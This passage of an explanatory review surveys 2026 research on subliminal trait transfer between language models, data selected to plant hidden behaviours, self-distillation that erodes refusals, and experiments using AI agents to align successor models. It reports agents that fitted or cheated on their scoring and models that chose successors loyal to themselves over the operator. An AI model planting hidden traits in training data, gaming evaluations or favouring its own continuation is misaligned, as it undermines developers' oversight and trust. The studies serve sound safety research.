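Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with low-rank training, but they regard this as a clue to how it works. A steering vector works like the ones Lindsey added to plant concepts, but its purpose is to change behaviour. The researchers computed one for the teacher,

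teacher's vector = average activations with the owl prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt,

and a similar one for the student, by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. Removing the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers eliminated almost all of the transfer. Undoing the change along the student's vector after training removed more than half of the preference.

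On this account, the prompt pushes the teacher's activations in one direction, which makes the teacher talk about owls and also slightly alters the numbers it generates in ways peculiar to that model. The filter removes the talk of owls but not the altered numbers, and a low-rank correction can reproduce those numbers most easily by learning the same push. The researchers tested some predictions of this account. Students learned even random vectors from a teacher's numbers, though these vectors had no recognisable effect on what the students said. Among 16 animals, the preferences that transferred were mostly for those where the vector alone could change the original model's preference. The vector could not do this for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences transferred.

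The optimizer also affected whether the trait was passed on. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without passing it on, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Adam and its variant AdamW scale each weight's updates separately, so small but consistent changes toward the trait could accumulate.

Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. The vector did not account for the whole effect in Qwen, most of their teacher models got the trait from a prompt, and full fine-tuning weakened the learning of steering vectors but did not eliminate it. Blank and colleagues also found the effect in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues did not. The two papers offer developers who fine-tune all the weights some reassurance about animal preferences passed on through numbers. They offer less reassurance about the strongest results, which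 Cloud and colleagues got through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI does not disclose its method.

### A teacher that only scores

In all of these experiments, the student trained on text that its teacher had written. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested a student that trained on its own text instead. They made a teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on one narrow kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice. The student, a copy of the original aligned model, then wrote answers to harmless questions, and the teacher only supplied the probability it would have given to each word the student chose. The student still became misaligned, more so than a student trained on the teacher's answers.

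Because this method separates the teacher from the text, the researchers could keep the same teacher and change the text, for example to mathematics problems. The text affected how much misalignment passed to the student, while the teacher determined where it appeared. For example, a teacher misaligned on tutoring produced a student that was most misaligned on tutoring, whatever the topic of the text. In a chain where each model grades its successor's work word by word, checking the text would therefore miss the source of the problem. Good behaviour can pass to the student in the same way, since an aligned teacher restored the alignment of a misaligned student. All these models had 7 to 14 billion weights and were trained with LoRA, so the objection about low-rank training applies here too.

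### Transfer between unrelated models

Subliminal learning through numbers mostly fails between unrelated models. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe a way to plant a trait that works across model families, and no model has to write anything for it. They start from an ordinary preference dataset, in which each entry has a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. To plant a behaviour such as replying in Spanish, they ask how an instruction to reply in Spanish would change a model's view of each pair:

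score = ln(*R* with the instruction) − ln(*R* without it),

where *R* is the probability of the preferred answer divided by that of the rejected one. If the preferred answer is normally twice as probable as the other, and 2.2 times as probable with the instruction, the score is ln(2.2 / 2), or about 0.1. They keep only the highest-scoring entries and train a student on them without the instruction.

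Each entry has only a faint connection with Spanish, but the connections add up. Suppose 10,000 entries each push a model by 0.01 units, at random towards Spanish or away from it. The pushes mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1 unit. If all 10,000 push towards Spanish, the total is 100 units. Students trained on the selected entries replied in Spanish although the data contained none. Other selections made students favour a particular animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the researchers, add that the experimenters had removed entries directly related to the target. They describe the effect as bringing out tendencies that the student already has. This may be why it works across architectures, since most language models can already speak Spanish or play an evil ruler.

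The result extends Pope's concern about biased filters. In Pope's example, someone could notice the imbalance by counting the texts, but this kind of selection can shift behaviour that none of the selected texts mentions. Aden-Ali and colleagues chose their entries deliberately, though. A model that curates data for its successor would have the same effect by accident only if its choices were consistently biased.

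Ordinary prose can also carry a preference between model families. The forum post *subliminal learning across models* describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B answered everyday requests while trying to express a love for one of five subjects, including New York City and Stalin. The experimenters deleted anything that matched any of about a hundred patterns for the subject. GPT-5-mini, which was given the subject and a description of the method, then rated each answer three times, and the experimenters removed any answer that scored above zero in any rating. Qwen, OLMo and Gemma students still picked up the preferences. Sometimes they came to admire a closely related subject instead, such as Lenin instead of Stalin or Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that transfer between models is possible when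 the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

Commenters on the post disputed whether this deserves the same name. The filtered text still had real associations with its subject, such as a fondness for public transport in the New York data, and any model can learn those. One commenter therefore expected it to be easier to monitor than a signal that exists only in one model's weights. A quick test partly supported this. Claude Opus 4.5 identified three of the five subjects when it had an explanation of the method. It identified only one of those three when told just that the data might be poisoned, which is all a developer looking for an unknown flaw would know.

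### Ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a trait through successive generations of a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples in which it named the owl. This teacher, generation 0, then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only answers made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these answers and became generation 1. Generation 1 produced the numbers for generation 2, and so on to generation 10, so only generation 0 trained on text that mentioned owls.

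The researchers ran three such lineages. For every generation, they counted how many of the model's answers to 20 questions about animals mentioned owls. They also used an internal probe to measure how far the model's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction that owl training had moved the teachers. To keep the test independent, they took this direction from the teachers of the other two lineages.

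| | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Internal shift, relative to the lineage's teacher | 100% | 71–80% | 56–58% |

The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The biggest loss came at the first step, the only one where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. The decline then slowed. By the retention formula, the share of owl mentions that passed to the next generation averaged 0.86 up to generation 5 and 0.93 from generation 5 to 10. If the share stayed at 0.93, about 5% of answers would still mention owls in generation 30, but if it kept rising towards 1, the trait might never disappear. Ten generations are too few to tell which would happen.

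The internal probe results also suggest that tests of a model's answers can miss a trait. All the students had trained with Qwen's standard system prompt. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty one, none of the 180 answers from generation 10 mentioned an owl, but the probe read positive on every question, at 26 to 29% of the teachers' level. The researchers then measured the difference in activations between a generation-10 student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activations. At the highest strength they used, and with the empty prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. It never mentioned owls when they did the same with two control lineages, one that never had the trait and one that had lost it.

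So a trait can remain in a model that shows no sign of it under one set of test conditions. But this probe would not help much in an ordinary safety check, because building it required the teachers, and so required knowing where the trait came from. A positive reading is also inconclusive, because a decoy direction with no owl content gave positive readings on the students too, although the teachers' direction gave readings of about zero on the control lineages. Vo and colleagues did not test whether a student that never shows the trait can still pass it on.

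Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter unexpectedly ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Some teachers answered mostly in words, which left their students very little to train on. One lineage with such a teacher lost the trait at once. The researchers picked two of the three successful lineages because their teachers' output passed the filter at a high rate, so the figures for these lineages are not estimates for a typical teacher.

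The experiment also covers only one harmless trait, one model and one small version of LoRA. With two larger versions, generation 1 hardly mentioned owls, though it was also trained on much less data. The lineages show that a trait can persist for ten generations even when a filter removes every word, but not how often a harmful trait would persist this way in a developer's training data.

### Copying and preferring

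A developer would worry more about a trait that grows. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven traits grew, including sycophancy, misalignment, contempt for humanity and a superstitious optimism called "lucky". ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They fine-tuned a model on a few examples of a trait, had it answer questions about personal dilemmas, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, and repeated this. They did not filter the trait out, so the text expressed it openly. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as growth if the score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

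The traits mostly declined or stayed constant. With enough data in each round, a mystical, effusive manner stayed at about the same level for 20 rounds. Growth was rare and sensitive to small changes in the setup. The lucky trait grew with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 starting examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. When the researchers replaced conversations with free-form documents, to imitate text on the web, the traits grew in 12 of 270 runs.

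The results changed with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always liked the newest version best. When each round continued from the latest weights, the lucky and mystical traits grew in most settings, sometimes until the model reached an extreme. They grew in only one setting when each round restarted from the original weights, and there the score stopped rising after the second round.

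This difference makes sense because a model that copies its predecessor perfectly ends up with the same trait at the same strength. The preference training rewarded whatever distinguished the latest model from the original, and the planted trait was the most obvious difference, so each round that continued from the latest weights strengthened the trait further. Roe and colleagues did not get the same growth with supervised fine-tuning from the latest weights, so continuing from those weights is not enough by itself.

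Models were often damaged as their traits grew stronger. The lucky model whose trait grew through copying ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and the misaligned one's documents became short and repetitive. A developer would notice this and not release such a model. Preference training is worse because the judge still rated the models mostly coherent, although their sentences became very short.

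### A harmless cue and harmful answers

All of these lineages began with a trait that someone had planted. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead started with models that refused harmful requests, without planting a trait. They used recursive self-distillation, with a fixed cue, such as the word "Excellent", as the teacher's extra context. They trained the models on 20 harmful requests, all of which the models at first refused or answered safely, with or without the cue. Each generation is a much smaller step than in the lineages, because it is a single update of the same model on a single answer.

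After repeated training in which the teacher wrote the answers, Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test, compared with 31% before. Phi-4 14B rose from 26% to 94%. None of these requests had appeared in training, and the models did as well as before on mathematics and following instructions. Adding the cue to a request left the original models' compliance unchanged or lowered it, so the cue did not cause compliance directly.

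| Extra context for Qwen3 14B | Who wrote the training answers | Compliance on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31% |
| "Excellent" | Teacher | 97% |
| "I like Owls" | Student | 73% |
| Comments from a simulated, friendly user | Teacher | Up to 64% |
| Comments from a simulated, friendly user | Student | Up to 55% |

The control experiment used the cue "Do not help with my request". Compliance fell or stayed about the same, so repeated self-distillation does not by itself make a model unsafe. The simulated users had instructions to accept refusals, and at first praised the refusals. This version is the most worrying for developers, who might well train a model on friendly conversations to improve its manner.

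Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a cause. Safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, where the model either begins a refusal or does not. A cue slightly changes the probabilities of those words, the student learns the change, and the cue then shifts the next teacher's probabilities further. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model begins with something other than a refusal once in 1,000 answers, and each round multiplies the odds of this by 1.1. It would do so in about 11% of answers after 50 rounds and about 93% after 100. The control cue would push the odds the other way.

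Their measurements fit this idea. The trained model's word probabilities differed from the original's mostly in the first few words of its answers. The effect also grew steadily with model size across the Qwen3 family. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, did not get worse, while compliance rose by 64 percentage points in the model with 32 billion weights. Larger models respond more to what is in their context, so a cue probably shifts their probabilities further. These are only correlations, and the researchers call the explanation a hypothesis.

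The results also depend on the choice of training questions. In preliminary trials, which were not a full experiment, models trained on randomly generated harmless questions did not become misaligned. The researchers then used one of their already misaligned models to search for harmless questions whose updates would shift a model towards unsafe answers. With these questions, compliance rose to 83% in Qwen3 14B and 70% in Phi-4 14B. Someone looking only at the questions would see nothing wrong, but a developer is unlikely to select such a set without a similar guide.

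The main percentages also come from the worst point in training. The researchers measured compliance on a separate set of questions after each pass through the data and reported results from the pass where it was highest. They excluded models that produced nonsense in more than 5% of answers, which tended to happen when training ran long enough. A developer who stopped earlier or tested for refusals during training would have caught the change. Mixing random harmless questions into the harmful ones did not prevent the change.

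### Training a model to agree with itself

Recursive self-distillation is one of many methods that use a model's own outputs as a standard. Africa and Mani tested seven others, which they call consistency training. One method has the model write three answers and trains it on the one it was most confident in. Another has the model revise its own draft and trains it on the revision. A third trains the model to give the same answer whether or not the question contains a misleading hint. They applied these methods to 108 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, after deliberately giving each model one of four faults.

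Most runs reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that arises from training on a narrow set of bad examples. The two most successful methods for reward hacking reduced it in 80% of runs. Sycophancy usually got worse, with only 12 to 42% of runs reducing it, depending on the method. Reliance on misleading correlations in the data hardly changed. These percentages count every run in which the trait decreased, regardless of how much.

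Africa and Mani proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have the fault. Suppose a model gives a faulty answer 40% of the time and picks the highest-scoring of three. If faulty answers always score higher than sound ones, it picks a faulty answer unless all three are sound, so its pick is faulty 78% of the time. If faulty answers always score lower, it picks one only when all three are faulty, which happens 6% of the time.

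In most of the experiments, however, scores were only weakly related to faults, so selection cannot be the main explanation. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers without any selection accounted for much of the improvement. Africa and Mani suggest that some faults are brittle and fade when a model retrains on its typical output, while others are coherent habits that appear in every version of an answer. Their sycophantic models had learned from examples in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer, but when tested they confirmed wrong answers too. "Agree with the user" is a simple rule that stays the same however the question is worded, and training for consistency could well strengthen it. Selection and revision also contributed to the growth in sycophancy.

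### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the training rewarded and in what carried over from one round to the next. Their results seem contradictory if they are all treated as tests of whether traits grow when models train on model-generated data.

| Experiment | Each round starts from | What the model learns to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Original model | Copy filtered numbers | Slow decline |
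| Roe and colleagues, copying | Original model | Copy the last model's text | Mostly decline or no change |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Original model | Prefer the last model's answers | Mostly no growth |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Last model | Prefer the last model's answers | Growth |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Last model | Answer as if it had seen a cue | Large growth, depending on the cue |
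| Africa and Mani | Faulty model, one round | Agree with itself | Growth or decline, depending on the fault |

Traits grew most reliably when the weights carried over between rounds and each round added a new push in the same direction. Vo and colleagues supplied a push only once, when they trained the first teacher, and every later round copied the trait imperfectly. The word "Excellent" added a push in every round. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting continual training as a defence, and restarting from the original weights would stop changes to the weights from carrying over. However, a developer who restarts also loses any skills that later rounds added to the weights. Restarting also doesn't remove a trait that the data still carries, as happened in the owl experiment. Repeating the "Excellent" experiment with restarts would show how well the defence works there.

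Filtering has a more modest effect than one might expect. A preference for owls lasted ten generations even after every word about owls was removed from the data, although the first student showed it about half as often as its teacher. Openly expressed traits lasted 20 rounds in experiments by Roe and colleagues, but those experiments used different traits and scoring methods, so the difference between the two results does not measure the effect of filtering. The amount of data that passes the filter may matter as much as its content. One lineage of owl-loving models ended when too little data passed, and the traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments were stable only when each round had plenty of data.

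The kind of trait matters at least as much. Preferences for some animals never transferred, and the same consistency training that reduced reward hacking increased sycophancy, so nobody can use the retention rate of the owl preference to predict what will happen to dishonesty. The effect of model size is even harder to judge, because only the experiment with cues measured a trend, and it stopped at 32 billion weights. If the proposed cause is right, the problem could be worse in the much larger models that leading companies train, though those companies also test for refusals and mix in other training that could counteract it. More encouragingly, Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on aligned data of almost any kind brought its misalignment close to zero, even when the data concerned a different task from the one that caused the misalignment.

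None of these experiments selected models for improvement at any task. A developer who trains successive generations in practice keeps the changes that raise scores, and this selection might remove a harmful trait or preserve it along with a useful skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether a model that practises on coding tasks chosen to improve its coding would lose its safety in the same gradual way.

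## Experiments in using AI to align its successors

A bad habit that passes from model to model does less damage if the developer removes most of it in each generation. By the retention formula, even a habit that would otherwise grow by a tenth each generation becomes rare if alignment training removes 80% of it from every new model and little of it arises anew. On this view, people and their current models restore alignment in each generation, so it does not have to survive a long chain of models. This depends on training continuing to remove that much of the habit. Developers can't deliberately remove a habit they haven't noticed, and if the current model does the removing, its own flaws may make it worse at the job.

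*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and then criticises a plan for using AI to align its successors. In this plan, the current AI agent and human researchers work out how to align a more capable successor. They combine their evidence to estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to align the next one. The plan requires a first agent that is not scheming, and steps in capability small enough that each agent can do the research needed to align its successor.

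### Principles in place of human labels

In 2022, Anthropic had models do much of the work of training a harmless assistant. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe the method:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to provoke bad behaviour. For example, it explains how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer and then rewrite it. It notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and advises against it. They repeat this several times, each time with a randomly chosen written principle.
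3. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle.
5. A preference model learns to predict these choices, along with human judgements of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score well with the preference model.

About ten principles replaced the human labels for harm, which normally number in the tens of thousands. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels. It also explained its objections instead of dodging questions.

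Bai and colleagues thought such methods could help people supervise more powerful systems if the supervising model stays aligned and its ability keeps up with that of the model it supervises. Their experiment did not test whether a supervisor's ability can keep up, because the supervising and supervised models came from the same series.

### Labels from a weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the supervisor is much less capable than the model it trains. They fine-tuned a small OpenAI model on correct answers to make a teacher. The teacher labelled new examples, and they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The teacher stands in for a person, or an older model, who has to supervise something smarter.

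They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score of the same large model when it is trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or 50% of the gap. A student that copied all the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of the gap. But a large model may already have learned the relevant concept in pretraining, in which case flawed labels can be enough to bring it out.

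When GPT-4 learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. Burns and colleagues raised this share to nearly 80% by adding a term to the loss that rewarded GPT-4 for confident answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher.

The results were much worse on the task closest to alignment, which was predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Developers train reward models to make these predictions and use them to train the chatbot. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%.

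Burns and colleagues also tried a chain in which each model labelled data for a somewhat larger one. On chess puzzles, three small steps worked better than one large step because students learned much more from a teacher close to their own size. The chain helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all with reward models, where even teachers close in size had worked badly. Keeping each generation only slightly ahead of its supervisor, as the plan requires, may therefore not be enough.

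The experiment was also easier than the real problem in some ways. The students were trained on human text, which includes examples of human-level performance on these tasks, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work. A future model may also imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's mistakes, because human mistakes are common in its training text.

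### Agents that worked on the same problem

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had given this problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion, both Qwen models. The main task was to pick the better of two chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

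People gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Without assigned directions, agents soon converged on a few approaches and progressed more slowly.

The 97% figure probably overstates how well the methods work. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they partly fitted their methods to the test, and some found ways to cheat that the researchers had not foreseen. Results on other tasks are better evidence. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code, which was still twice the human result. A second method worked for mathematics but failed for code.

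Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. This method treats each of the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence and combines it with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student is 80% sure that answer A is better, but the teacher chooses B, and on examples like this the teacher is right 60% of the time. The combined probability of A is

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%,

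so the student trains on a label that still favours A. With the small models, this had recovered 78% of the gap. With Sonnet 4, it raised the score by only half a point, which could easily be chance. The larger model's initial opinions on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those opinions in too crude a way, since they let the model answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first. They did not try the method that had reached 97%, so the failure does not show that none of the agents' ideas would work on a large model.

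Anthropic adds in *When AI builds itself* that people chose the problem and created the scoring. Wen and colleagues expect this work to become the main bottleneck, because if agents can improve almost any score, researchers will have to spend their time finding scores worth improving.

### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the approach to ten faults that developers want to remove, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

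The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for the fault at once. On each benchmark, the researchers measured

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

where 1 is a perfect score. They combined the shares by a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another counts as 30%, whereas closing 40% on both counts as 40%. The agents could not use benchmark data or have a stronger model write the training examples, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

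For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the faults in almost every comparison made using Petri, a tool that uses one AI system to draw another into difficult situations over several turns and look for misconduct. The improvement did not carry over when the agents worked with only one benchmark. The faults did not disappear, and in two comparison runs on sycophancy the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

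For seven of the faults, 28 safety researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine them. They also found that starting agents from a human idea did not improve the results, and neither did giving agents different directions, which Wen and colleagues had found useful.

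Most of the agents' methods trained a model on its own outputs. To reduce sycophancy, for example, nearly all of them had the model write answers that did not give in to the user, then trained it on those answers. Before each run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method and the reasons for it. This requires more understanding than a blind search does, but which methods survived still depended on their scores, which did not show what had changed inside the model.

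In the experiment that comes closest to aligning a real successor, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison may favour Sonnet 5's version, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this audit score. The early model had also been trained on some data about good behaviour. Still, the result suggests that a slightly weaker model can do a useful part of the alignment work, at least for faults that an audit can detect.

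### Good behaviour from pretraining onwards

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well use to make the model more capable. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to make good behaviour more durable by starting earlier in training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. The models then answered questions that each offered a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

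| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, familiar kinds of situation | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus invented documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus invented documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text. They described situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

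All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI still made the bad choice only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model. The method lowered average performance on tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

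After the later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI also made fewer bad choices than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. So pretraining can have lasting effects, but not always in the direction a developer would expect. The questions also measured how a small model chooses between two options, which may differ from what an agent does during days of work.

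### Measuring drift from the first model

A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor can miss slow change. If every generation moves 0.05 units in the same direction and the alarm sounds at 0.44, no single step triggers it, though the tenth model is 0.45 units from the first. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, therefore measure drift from the first model:

drift = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in format + 0.12 × change in vocabulary.

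They set the weights and the alarm threshold using a small set of examples that people had labeled for drift. The system also checks for violations of explicit rules, such as a ban on made-up facts, and estimates the risk that a new cycle will undo earlier gains.

In tests with Qwen3-8B, scores rose by 18% in programming and 17% in mathematics, while average drift stayed below the threshold and the system found no broken rules. Truthfulness improved by only 4%, with 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. However, the model improved its answers by responding to feedback in its prompt and was never retrained, so the experiment did not follow changes in weights through several generations. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled within 20 cycles.

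A fixed starting point is still a sensible idea, and a developer could use one for real generations of models. But the drift score counts improvements as drift, such as when a model stops lying, and it doesn't detect flaws that carry over unchanged from the first model. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not reveal flaws in the starting model.

### What a model would choose for its successor

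These methods assume that the model doing the work tries to give its successor the values people asked for. Salib expected an AI to want a successor that shared its own goals. Hao and Ho (2026) found in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* that this can depend on what a model has learned to call "I".

The researchers fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short exchanges about the model's identity. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, the running process, the whole family of models, the model's objective or its preferences. The exchanges contained no wishes or value judgements. The models were then given a hypothetical in which they had built a more capable successor and would soon be retired. They could train the successor to be a continuation of themselves, to put their instructions before the operator's, or to follow the operator.

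| What "I" meant | Continue the model | Obey the model first | Follow the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Objective | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The change was large only where the successor could count as the same self. A successor cannot have the old model's weights or be the same running process, but it can belong to the same family or have the same preferences. When the models could adjust the successor's training data, they usually gave more weight to their own idea of what "I" means.

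The models without special training were not always neutral. In one scenario, where the model was the last one with its preferences and had to set the successor's configuration permanently, they chose to keep their own preferences in 98% of answers.

Hao and Ho describe a model's choice to continue itself as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario openly offered that option. The models only picked from a list, and the researchers trained each version once, with a small correction to the weights. They did not test whether a model would slip its preferences into real training data. The results still give developers a reason to be careful about how they describe a model to itself, and not to let it choose its successor's goals.

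### Can alignment research keep pace?

Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues gave their agents problems that people could already score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people cannot yet reliably score the most important parts of alignment research. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it a real chance to do so. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well the results predict the model's behaviour when the stakes are real. People often misjudge such questions, and they may discover a mistake only after the developer has deployed a dangerous model.

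Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be especially hard to catch, even if the agents are not scheming. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

People can also underestimate the risk if they combine results as though they were independent. Suppose a model initially has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, which would make the papers worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, some 50 times as high, even if every experiment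 was done correctly. Agents that share weights and training data are particularly likely to share assumptions.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) adds that automation may speed up capability research more than alignment research, because code and mathematics are easier to score than honesty. People would also struggle to keep up with the output. Lermen estimates that 10,000 fast agents could write about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time readers could read roughly 100 million words.

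Some researchers are more hopeful, including Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike does not think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. But they may only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and more trustworthy, which Leike considers much easier. That AI could then work on the harder problem. Leike also points out that models have become better aligned with each version, but concedes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman.

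The alignment researchers whom Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether such an AI is trustworthy enough, and no agreement on what would be good enough. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic argues that automating alignment research will be crucial, but accepts that AI must already be substantially aligned before people can safely use it for this work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that anybody knows how to align superhuman AI, but thinks there may be no better option than using AI for alignment research if progress speeds up.

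Chen and colleagues suggest ways to make more failures measurable. A system could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, which agents could use to search for a remedy. Another system could predict a new model's likely failures from its training and from the failures of earlier models. If these tools worked, the time between finding a failure and reducing it might shrink to days. They would help less with failures that a model hides or that appear only during days of work. Experiments on failures that take days to appear are slow, and Chen and colleagues expect this to let alignment fall behind capability.

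A general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would be a stronger answer, because it would let a supervisor train a model to do work that the supervisor cannot reliably judge. Wen and colleagues hope for such a solution. The poor results with reward models and the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 suggest that it is not close, though the agents' rapid progress on small models is a reason to keep trying.

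Researchers can test part of the dispute now. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents difficult research questions that people have answered since the agents' training data ended. They also propose having non-experts supervise agents on work that only experts can normally judge, then asking the experts how many mistakes got through.

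## What AI companies report about AI-built AI

Only the leading AI companies can see how much AI contributes to their largest models, although anyone with a few GPUs can study how an agent trains a small one. Anthropic has published the most about this, starting with *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The essay's data show that Claude is doing a growing share of the work, but it is harder to tell from them which kinds of work make each new model better.

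### Code and infrastructure

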